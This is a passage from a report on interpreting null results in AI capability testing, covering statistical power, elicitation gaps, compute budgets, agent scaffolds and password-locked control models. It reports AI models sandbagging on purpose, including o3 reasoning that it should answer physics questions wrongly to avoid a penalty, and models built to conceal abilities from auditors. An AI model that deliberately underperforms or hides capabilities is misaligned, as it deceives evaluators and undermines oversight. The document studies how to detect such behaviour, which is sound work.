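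To show that a model's success rate is below a threshold of 5%, with the conventional 5% risk of error, an exact test requires 59 attempts if none succeed, or 93 if one does. Twenty attempts are too few even if all of them fail, because a model right at the threshold would produce that result 36% of the time. Even 59 attempts may not be enough in practice. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well below the threshold, would fail all 59 only 55% of the time, so an evaluator who planned for exactly 59 would often be unable to support a true claim. Statisticians call such a test underpowered. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities relied on tests that were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

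They also adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which recalculates the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops once it is decisive. When the capability is absent, their version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average for the same guarantees. For example, the test might compare success rates of 5% and 1%. Each failure multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each success multiplies them by 5. Seventy-three failures in a row bring the likelihood ratio down to 1/20, but each success takes about 39 more failures to offset.

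An evaluator who tests many capabilities needs more failed attempts on each, because the chance of wrongly clearing at least one grows with the number of tests. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities and the tests are independent, an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of error on each has a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of error by the number of tests, which here raises the required number of failures per capability from 59 to 104. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and a less strict one named after the statistician R. J. Simes.

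A fixed-sample test can also go wrong if the testers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, because each check is another chance to get a good result by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for a related quantity, the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Its upper bound holds at every step simultaneously, so a developer can check it as often as it likes and stop when it falls below a chosen level. On records of real coding agents, the bound was tighter than a standard one that is valid only for a single check. Li and colleagues note that no useful bound could be fixed before seeing any data, since the failures might be spread over so many rare kinds that the next one is almost always new.

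The Bayesian likelihood ratio doesn't need this kind of correction. The likelihood of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60 whether the tester planned 60 attempts or stopped there out of boredom. But the tester has to report every attempt, including any successful run before a restart.

### When capable models differ

The calculations so far use the same success rate p for every capable model. Real models differ, and a set of models with an average success rate of 5% can include some that hardly ever succeed.

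If the chance of success varies independently from one attempt to the next, as when the tester picks a new task at random each time, the chance that all n attempts fail is still (1 − p)^n, where p is the average chance of success. But this formula underestimates the miss rate when differences persist across attempts. Suppose that half of the capable models succeed 9.9% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, for an average of 5%. After 60 attempts on each model, the tester will have detected nearly all of the first group and missed 94% of the second. The overall miss rate is 47%, compared with 4.6% if every capable model succeeded 5% of the time.

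A smoother example uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In Beta(1, 19), the density of p is 19(1 − p)^18, which is highest at zero and falls steadily, with a mean of 0.05. Averaging the miss rate over this distribution gives

miss rate = ∫ (1 − p)^n × 19(1 − p)^18 dp = 19/(19 + n),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. After 20 attempts it is 49%, and after 60 it is 24%. Beta(0.5, 9.5) also has a mean of 0.05 but puts even more of the models near zero.

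| Attempts | Every capable model at 5% | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(0.5, 9.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 49% | 56% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 24% | 37% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 8.7% | 21% |
| Needed for a 5% miss rate | 59 | 361 | about 3,700 |

All three columns agree after one attempt, so a tester who measured only the average success rate could not tell them apart. They diverge with more attempts because capable models with high success rates tend to succeed early, so those still failing are more likely to have low rates. Under Beta(1, 19), about 17% of capable models have a success rate below 1%, but among those that have failed 60 times, the share is 55%. Later failures are therefore weaker evidence. The first multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.95, while the sixty-first multiplies them by 0.99.

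Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern when small language models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems and when attackers repeatedly tried to get larger models to comply with 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as (1 − p)^n predicts. The average across problems or requests usually shrank much more slowly, as a power of n, because a few very hard ones made up more and more of the failures. They proved that a power law of this kind requires the distribution of p to follow a power law near zero. For Beta(1, 19) the miss rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, and for Beta(0.5, 9.5) in proportion to 1/√n.

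Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was the exception in their data. Attackers jailbroke it on every request within the allotted attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues studied differences between tasks, whereas an evaluator interpreting a null result needs to know about differences between capable models. The same mathematics applies, but how widely capable models vary has to be measured separately.

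In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate the distribution of success rates across a set of problems from a modest number of attempts. They fit a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem and use it to predict the success rate over many more attempts. Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 attempts per problem. They recommend using most of the attempts on the hardest problems, because the success rates closest to zero almost entirely determine how much later attempts add. However, the method needs some successes. If every attempt has failed, the best-fitting success rate is zero, so the evaluator has to take the distribution from other models or tasks.

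The size of this problem also depends on how "capable" is defined. If it means succeeding at least one time in ten under the test conditions, every capable model has a p of at least 0.1, and 60 failures would leave a miss rate of at most 0.2%. But if the definition refers to an actor with better tools or more time than the testers have, some capable models can again have a p near zero, because a model may succeed regularly for that actor and hardly ever in the test.

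### Failures that repetition cannot fix

Kazdan and colleagues assume that a model has some chance, however small, of solving each problem, which implies that it will succeed given enough attempts. But if the test lacks a tool that the task requires, or the model deliberately fails every time, more attempts will fail too.

Let u be the probability that, if the model is capable, the set-up cannot bring out the capability however often the testers run it. A capable model yields a null result either because the set-up can't reach its ability, with probability u, or because the set-up could reach it but all n attempts happened to fail. So

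miss rate = u + (1 − u) × (sampling miss rate),

where the sampling miss rate is (1 − p)^n or its average over different values of p. More attempts can shrink the second term to nothing, but the first stays where it is, and the miss rate never falls below u.

With no false positives, the posterior can't fall below πu/(πu + 1 − π) either. If u is 0.3 and the prior π is 0.5, the floor is 0.15/0.65, or 23%. With p at 0.05, the posterior is 36% after 20 attempts and 25% after 60, and endless further attempts would lower it by less than two more points. By then, about 90% of the capable models that remain undetected are ones that the set-up can't reach. (The limit of 17% in the earlier example of concealment comes from the same formula, with u at 0.2.)

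A tester with money left after 60 attempts would therefore probably do better to spend it on improving the set-up than on more attempts. Doubling the attempts to 120 would lower the posterior from 25% to 23%. Improving the set-up so that u falls from 0.3 to 0.15 would lower it from 25% to 16% with no extra attempts.

A second set-up may help if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose each of two set-ups has a u of 0.3. If they miss the capability independently, the probability that both miss it is 0.09, and the lowest possible posterior is 8%. If both miss it in the same models, the joint u is still 0.3 and the lowest possible posterior is still 23%. Two versions of the same prompt are probably closer to the second case than, say, prompting and fine-tuning are.

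A string of failures can't show how large u is, because a model that lacks the capability and a model whose capability the set-up can't elicit both fail every time.

### Harm rates and capabilities

Kaur generalises the formula for n attempts to allow both kinds of model to succeed sometimes. If q1 is the probability that one trial elicits harm when risk is elevated, and q0 is the probability when risk is acceptable, n independent trials without harm have a likelihood ratio of

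[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The elevated harm rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%. If none of the prompts produces harm, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, which lowers the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 44%. A clean result on 520 prompts bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, well above both rates, so it provides little evidence for one over the other.

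Kaur calculates how the evidence changes as harm becomes rarer, always comparing a given rate with half that rate over 520 prompts:

| Elevated harm rate | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits for the lower rate | 2.8 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits for the lower rate | 0.9 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
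| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | 1.0 bit for the higher rate |

As harmful outputs become rarer, the evidence from a clean result approaches zero, because 520 prompts would probably produce no harmful outputs at either rate. The evidence from one harmful output approaches one bit, because such an output is about twice as likely at double the rate.

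A short calculation gives the harm rate at which the two kinds of result carry equal evidence. In natural logarithms, a clean result contributes about np(1 − r) in favour of the lower rate, where p is the elevated rate and r is the lower rate as a fraction of it. A single harmful output contributes ln(1/r) in favour of the higher rate, minus the same np(1 − r) for the prompts that stayed harmless. Setting the two equal gives

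p = ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)),

which gives the earlier figure of about 0.13% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. With 100,000 prompts the crossing point drops to about 0.0007%, so a larger test makes clean results useful for much rarer harms.

The number of prompts required still rises quickly as the elevated rate falls. A clean test needs 458 prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate if the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

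Kaur's ratio helps to tell how often a model produces the harmful output, not whether it can, because a model with a harm rate of 0.05% and one with a rate of 0.1% can both produce it. For the capability itself, q0 is zero, and the same 520 clean prompts have the earlier ratio of 0.59, which is stronger evidence than 0.77. That assumes u is zero. If u is 0.3, the ratio is 0.72.

Harm rates also depend on how often the model refuses. A test that finds no harmful output with the safeguards on can therefore be good evidence about what ordinary users will encounter but poor evidence about what the model could do without those safeguards.

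### What counts as one attempt

Every formula with an exponent of n depends on counting attempts correctly, and the number of prompts is often the wrong count. Test writers commonly produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that fails on one version will tend to fail on the others. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get the effective sample size, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 153.

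Published results don't always make the right unit clear. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report gives the number of prompts that produced a harmful response, not the total number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate how often a prompt produces at least one harmful response in five tries, but not how often a single response is harmful, which is what a user would experience.

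Kaur treats the effective sample size as a rough guide and sensibly prefers to model the correlation directly. If the success rates of capable models follow a Beta(1, 19) distribution, the correlation between attempts by the same model is 1/21, and 60 attempts have an effective sample size of 16. With n = 16, (1 − 0.05)^n gives a miss rate of about 45%, but the exact rate is 24%. The correction rightly raises the estimate, but in this case by far too much.

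Adaptive testing reduces the number of trials further. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert who revises each one after seeing the last reply as one trial, because the prompts are not independent and their chances of success change as the expert learns. The relevant probability is that of the whole campaign finding the capability, which may be far higher than for a hundred unrelated prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign that elicits harm from 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones provides 3.2 bits of evidence that a model is acceptable when it fails. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that if high-risk models produced harm on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%.

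For a second trial, the testers must start over with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first campaign. By Kaur's formula, five such campaigns that all fail have a likelihood ratio of (0.1/0.9)^5, or about 1 in 59,000. This requires each campaign to have an independent 90% chance of exposing the same high-risk model. If the method instead always exposes 90% of high-risk models and never exposes the other 10%, the miss rate is still 10% after five campaigns, but each restart gives an acceptable model another chance to trigger a false alarm. If those alarms are independent, the share of acceptable models that trigger none falls from 90% after one campaign to 59% after five. The likelihood ratio then rises from 0.11 to 0.17, so the five failures together are weaker evidence than the first alone.

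## How often have capable models failed tests of what they could do?

Nobody keeps count of how often capable models fail tests, but testers have several times repeated a test with better elicitation and compared the scores. Some scores rose from near zero to near perfect, while others barely changed. The size of the change probably depends largely on why the model failed the first time, which also determines whether more attempts would have helped.

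### Why capable models fail

| Cause of the failure | Would more attempts help? |
|---|---|
| The task needs a tool that the model doesn't have | No, unless the model can install or build it |
| The agent program (the scaffolding that lets the model act) handles it badly | Sometimes, if the program derails only some runs |
| The computing budget runs out | Only if some runs happen to finish early |
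| The model refuses | Sometimes, if it refuses only part of the time |
| The test task is harder than the real one | Yes, but slowly, if the model has some chance of success |
| The grader rejects a correct answer | Only if the grader is erratic |
| The model sandbags | Not if it does so every time |

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of agent logs and compared their findings with other evaluators' reports. In many evaluations, tool-use errors account for at least half of the failed tasks. Some of these errors are due to the model's own incompetence, but others come from the test's set-up. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

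Grading errors also hide what models can do. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict marking on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Kirgis and colleagues also checked the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test, and found flaws in 25 of them, including ambiguous instructions and answer keys that broke the airline's stated policy. Repeating a task does not correct for a wrong answer key. They estimate that, because of these flaws, the test understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents could complete a task on all five attempts.

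Refusals can be hard to spot. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec (2025) collected 6,390 records of nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks ten times each. Kirgis and colleagues cite the paper for the distinction between a hard refusal, in which the model openly declines, and a soft refusal, in which it stops engaging without explanation. Scorers count both as failures, and a soft refusal is easy to mistake for inability.

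A test can also be harder than the real-world use it represents. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes runs in which GPT-5 finished by offering further help to a nonexistent user. People normally use Codex, OpenAI's coding program, interactively, checking its work as it goes. A human attacker would do the same, so a test that demands full autonomy may fail a model that could do the job with occasional guidance.

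Sandbagging is the hardest cause to rule out because the model works against the tester. Kirgis and colleagues quote a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that scoring too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer wrongly on purpose.

### Low scores that better elicitation overturned

The best-known cases of low scores that later rose sharply come from early hacking tests. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) uses them to argue that evaluators often underestimate models. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows, a common software flaw, and 24% on advanced memory corruption tests. In 2024, Google's Project Zero security team modified the agent program for Project Naptime, and the rates rose to 100% and 76%.

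InterCode-CTF is a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player finds a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a system. The first reported success rate was at most 40%. A team that included Petrov and Volkov reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work. Part of that gain may come from a better model, since the benchmark dates from 2023 and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024.

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research then invited outsiders to try eliciting hacking ability from AI models. In March 2025 they arranged for AI agents to enter two hacking competitions. The first had 20 challenges that an agent could solve without contacting any other machine. Palisade had set the difficulty so that one of its own agents would solve about half. That agent solved 14. Four of the seven entrants, including a second Palisade agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, solved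 19.

The second competition, a week later, had 62 challenges. CAI, an outside team's agent that had taken about 500 hours to develop, solved 20. Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. The 5 came from the Claude Code agent that had matched CAI's score the week before. The main reason for the gap was that about two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. More attempts would not have solved those 41 or so challenges. The design limitation doesn't explain the whole gap, because Palisade's best agent solved at most a quarter of the remaining 21. The competition compared whole agents, so differences between their underlying models may also have contributed.

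### Larger computing budgets

Hacking tests have also provided much of the recent evidence on computing budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which an amateur could easily afford.

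AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the effect of larger token budgets in hours of human work. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that would take about 14 hours. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested finished the 32-step corporate range on a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every model, including Mythos Preview, would therefore probably have failed to finish the range, however often the testers repeated the test.

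To find out whether the same is true outside hacking, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model had ten long attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it did not. The gains from going beyond the usual budget varied greatly:

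| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

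The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that a tenfold increase from 1 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This fits the experiment with feedback, in which the chance to resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the model learned whether they were correct and only 9 when it did not. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack worked, so hacking tests with small computing budgets are especially likely to miss a capability. Advice on biology may be closer to HealthBench, in which case a small budget would matter less, but a single medical benchmark is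 weak evidence for that.

McFadyen and colleagues also score generously, counting a task as solved if any submitted answer is correct, even when the model could not have identified which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Generous scoring is appropriate when the user can recognise a correct answer, but it overstates what a model could do for a novice who can't.

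Newer models tend to gain more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A budget that was large enough for one generation of models can therefore be too small for the next, so the same test can miss capabilities more often.

### Different agent programs

Palisade's trouble came from an obvious gap in its software, but competent agent programs can also produce very different scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three agent programs on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and acting, and 84% with a program that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst programs differed by only 4 percentage points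 on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts spoiled by a technical fault. If those count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two programs, so the comparison mixes the effects of the program and the tools. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the program, but on the harder questions, excluding spoiled attempts, Opus depended on it more than the two weaker Anthropic models did.

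Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found similar unevenness in 2026 when they analysed public results for 18 models. Most of the specialised programs were more accurate than a general-purpose one, but on GAIA, switching to the specialised program helped some models and harmed others. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a more elaborate program brings a test closer to the model's limit. Gundlach and colleagues recommend estimating a system's maximum capability by running several programs and taking the best result.

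### Retests that found little

Some retests have found only small gains. In March 2024, METR tested GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy agent tasks. With the same simple agent program, the raw model completed about 5% of the tasks and the version released in June 2023, after further training by OpenAI, completed about 30%, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then added better prompts and tools, along with a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the score by only another 8 points, to 38%, and the gain was not statistically significant.

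METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for such tasks. However, a statistically insignificant gain is only weak evidence of no gain. Each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so the results are consistent with a true gain of zero or of about 16 points. METR also had only limited access to the model for fine-tuning, and still expected that it could be improved substantially.

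METR's February 2026 comparison is stronger evidence because the alternatives were commercial products that their developers had optimised for their own models. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose programs by estimating each agent's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's own program in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

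McFadyen and colleagues analysed the results of ten models, again including Opus 4.5, on AISI's hacking tasks. All ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The same model can apparently be near its limit on one set of tasks and well short of it on another.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that the elicitation gap has probably narrowed or held steady since GPT-4. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training should bring out most of the model's easily accessible ability on similar tasks. Evaluators can then use performance on those tasks to estimate roughly what a model might do on messier ones with better elicitation.

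Greenblatt allows for exceptions. One is that a decent amount of effort could plausibly make models much more helpful with biological weapons. Developers have little reason to train a model to be good at that. METR similarly wrote in 2024 that dangerous abilities may be further from the tasks OpenAI had optimised for, which would leave more room for easy improvements. Very large computing budgets are another exception. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt tentatively estimates that well-elicited public models could succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years.

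### From score gaps to a miss rate

Scores from a weaker and a stronger set-up on the same tasks give a rough measure of how much the weaker one missed. If the weaker set-up solved 40% of the tasks and the stronger one solved 92%, the weaker one missed at least 52 of every 92 tasks that the stronger one solved, or 57%. The share is higher if the weaker set-up solved some tasks that the stronger one did not.

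| Test | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up | Share missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | 5% | 100% | 95% |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | 24% | 76% | 68% |
| InterCode-CTF | 40% | 92% | 57% |
| Second competition, Palisade's best agent and CAI | 5 of 62 | 20 of 62 | 75% |
| GAIA, harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 33% |
| GAIA, harder questions, GPT-5.5 | 76% | 82% | 7% |
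| METR's 2024 tasks, raw GPT-4 and best agent | 5% | 38% | 87% |
| METR's 2024 tasks, simple agent and best agent | 30% | 38% | 21% |

If these shares were miss rates and the tests had no false positives, the likelihood ratio of a null result would range from 0.07 to 0.95. Starting from a 50% prior that a model has the capability, a null result would lower the probability to about 7% at a ratio of 0.07, but only to 49% at 0.95.

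But a miss rate is the share of capable models that fail a given test. The share of tasks that one model failed is close to that rate only if the dangerous task resembles a random pick from the tasks that the stronger set-up can solve. Dangerous tasks tend to be long and awkward to set up, so a typical pick is probably easier than the dangerous task. The stronger set-up was also only the best so far, and a better one would raise the share missed.

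Most of these low scores were also not strictly null results. Whether an evaluator would have called the model incapable depends on the threshold, and a small elicitation gap can change that conclusion only when the model scores close to the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the two InterCode-CTF scores lead to opposite conclusions. METR's 30% and 38% are both below 50%, so the extra elicitation would not have changed the conclusion, but with a threshold of 35% it would have.

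The gap seems to depend more on how much the first testers left out than on the year. Large gaps come mostly from tests that used raw models or bare agent programs, or that lacked tools. A test that gives a fully trained model suitable tools and a generous budget probably misses much less, at least on software tasks. For long hacking tasks capped at a few million tokens, the evidence from 2026 suggests a high miss rate even with competent testers.

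### Why published reversals are a biased sample

Averaging these cases would not give a typical miss rate, because they are not a random sample of tests. A reversal becomes known only if one team publishes a low score and another team suspects it is too low and manages to raise it. Testers who try better prompts and gain nothing have little reason to publish. Under AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, researchers report negative as well as positive results to their colleagues, which guards against this bias inside the institute but doesn't correct the public record. AISI also mentions research that equates the benefit of elicitation techniques with 5 to 20 times more training compute, but that figure presumably describes techniques that worked.

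The choice of tasks can also exaggerate the gap. METR acknowledges that it kept some groups of tasks in its 2024 study only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one of them. This removed tasks that every agent would have failed, which probably enlarged the differences between agents.

Other omissions bias the record in the opposite direction. Some capable models fail and nobody tests them again, or the second team makes the same mistake as the first. A list of reversals omits these models, as well as any that sandbag against both teams.

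Progress between models can also be mistaken for better elicitation, as may have happened with InterCode-CTF. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It found that the median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. That gap is about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it is growing by about 4 points a year. The gap was only 3.5 points in the 746 scored papers that gave the dates of their tests.

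About half of the abstracts in the audit draw conclusions about "AI" in general, so readers may treat an old model's failure as evidence about current ones. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models state whether the reasoning mode was on, so readers often can't tell whether a later success came from the model or from the settings. The audit compares different models, so it doesn't measure an elicitation gap, and Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that any particular result would reverse with a newer model.

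Even a complete list of reversals would not give the miss rate, because it leaves out how many capable models testers examined. Suppose six capable models failed a test at first and passed it later. If another 24 capable models passed the first time, the miss rate was 6 in 30, or 20%. If another 594 did, it was 6 in 600, or 1%.

Retesting a random sample of failures would remove much of the selection bias, but it would estimate the posterior probability that a model that failed is capable, not the miss rate. In the earlier example of 100 models, a perfect retest of all 76 failures would show that 16 of them, or 21%, are capable. The miss rate is 40%, because 16 of the 40 capable models failed. Calculating it also requires counting the 24 capable models that passed the first time, which a study of failures leaves out.

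## How can a test's sensitivity be measured?

The direct way to measure a test's sensitivity is to run it on positive controls, which are models that have already shown the capability in some other way. An evaluator has to know beforehand which models are capable in order to count the ones the test misses. If the test finds the capability in 9 of 12 such models, its estimated sensitivity is 75% and its estimated miss rate is 25%.

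### Positive and negative controls

The controls have to go through the same full procedure as the real model, with the same prompts, tools, computing budget, grading and deadline, because changing any of these changes s. The testers should also work blind, with someone outside the team mixing the controls with other models and keeping the list of which is which. A tester who knows that a model is capable will probably keep trying until it succeeds, and give up sooner on a model that seems hopeless.

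Negative controls are models that lack the capability, and the share of them that the test classifies as capable is an estimate of f. They matter most when elicitation includes further training, since training can teach a model the capability. They are also harder to find than positive controls, because a few genuine successes can be enough to show that a model has a capability, while showing that it lacks one is more difficult. Evaluators may have to settle for a model so small or so old that nobody doubts it lacks the capability.

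Some positive controls occur naturally. AISI could use the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, which completed Cooling Tower, to check whether a cheaper version of that range still detects the capability. However, testing an honest model doesn't show whether the test would catch one that conceals its ability, and some dangerous capabilities may not have a natural control yet. Researchers have therefore built "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Testers use the password to confirm that a model has the ability, then try to elicit the same ability without it.

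### What testers have recovered from locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced these controls to find out when fine-tuning reveals an ability that prompting does not. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it took a few hundred demonstrations.

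Poor demonstrations worked less well, even in large numbers. Given demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When testers had no demonstrations but could recognise a correct answer, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. If a capability exceeds that of any available expert or trusted model, testers may have both poor demonstrations and too few correct answers to reward.

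*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a team from AISI and two partner organisations, comes closest to a blind trial with both kinds of control. One group prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, concealed some of their ability, and the other three did not. A second group had to identify the concealing models without knowing how many there were or how the first group had made them.

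In the first phase, the testers spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Prompting misled them because it raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's. Their measurements of internal activity pointed to deception in Cedar, but they did not trust the method enough to act on it. In the second phase, they had up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

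Training on one correct demonstration worked much better than that score suggests. It restored both concealing models' full performance on the task the demonstration came from. The testers caught Cedar this way but ran out of time before trying it on the hacking challenges, the only task on which Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. So the technique worked on both concealing models, but the procedure the testers carried out identified one out of two in each phase. The lower figure is closer to the sensitivity an evaluator needs to estimate, because real tests also have deadlines.

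Other kinds of training were less reliable. Training on one task restored Cedar's performance on others but did not restore Oak's hacking performance, and training the models to stop refusing requests did not restore either model's performance. Testing a helpful-only version of a model may therefore rule out refusal, but not concealment, as the reason for a failed attempt.

The honest models also improved after training. One demonstration raised the score of an honest model called Baobab by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the testers continued to suspect it of sandbagging. That suspicion was wrong, but the higher score may still have reflected a real capability, because the training could have brought out an ability that ordinary prompts had missed. The result is a false positive for the capability only if the demonstration taught the model the ability. This probably happened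 with noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could do well by repeating the moves it had seen.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden performance without retraining. Their method compares a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it conceals its ability, and sets the part that differs to its honest value while the model runs. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. (A figure above 100% means the model beat its own score with the password.) Adding random noise to the models' weights recovered at most 3%.

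The same method recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on programming tasks in three models specialised for code, but only 39% in a general-purpose one. The method failed on a harder kind of control, a model that disrupts its own internal activity whenever the password is missing. It lowered that model's performance by 11% of the gap, and fine-tuning did little better. Le and colleagues also ran two negative controls. Editing a random part of the activity recovered almost nothing, and the usual edit did not reduce an honest model's performance.

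These figures overstate what a tester could expect from an unfamiliar model, because the method took its honest values from runs in which the locked model had the password. Le and colleagues tried to recover hidden knowledge of hazardous biology and hacking. They recovered about 90% of it using values from a few password runs on harmless science questions, but only about 28% with a version of the method that never used the password.

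In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) show how much recovery can vary between models. They instructed four models to underperform on MMLU and tried several ways of overcoming the instruction. One was to "prefill" the answer by writing its opening words, so that the model seems already committed to answering correctly. The table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points.

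| Model | Prefilled answer | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning (low-cost version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +40.5 | +45.8 | +29.8 |
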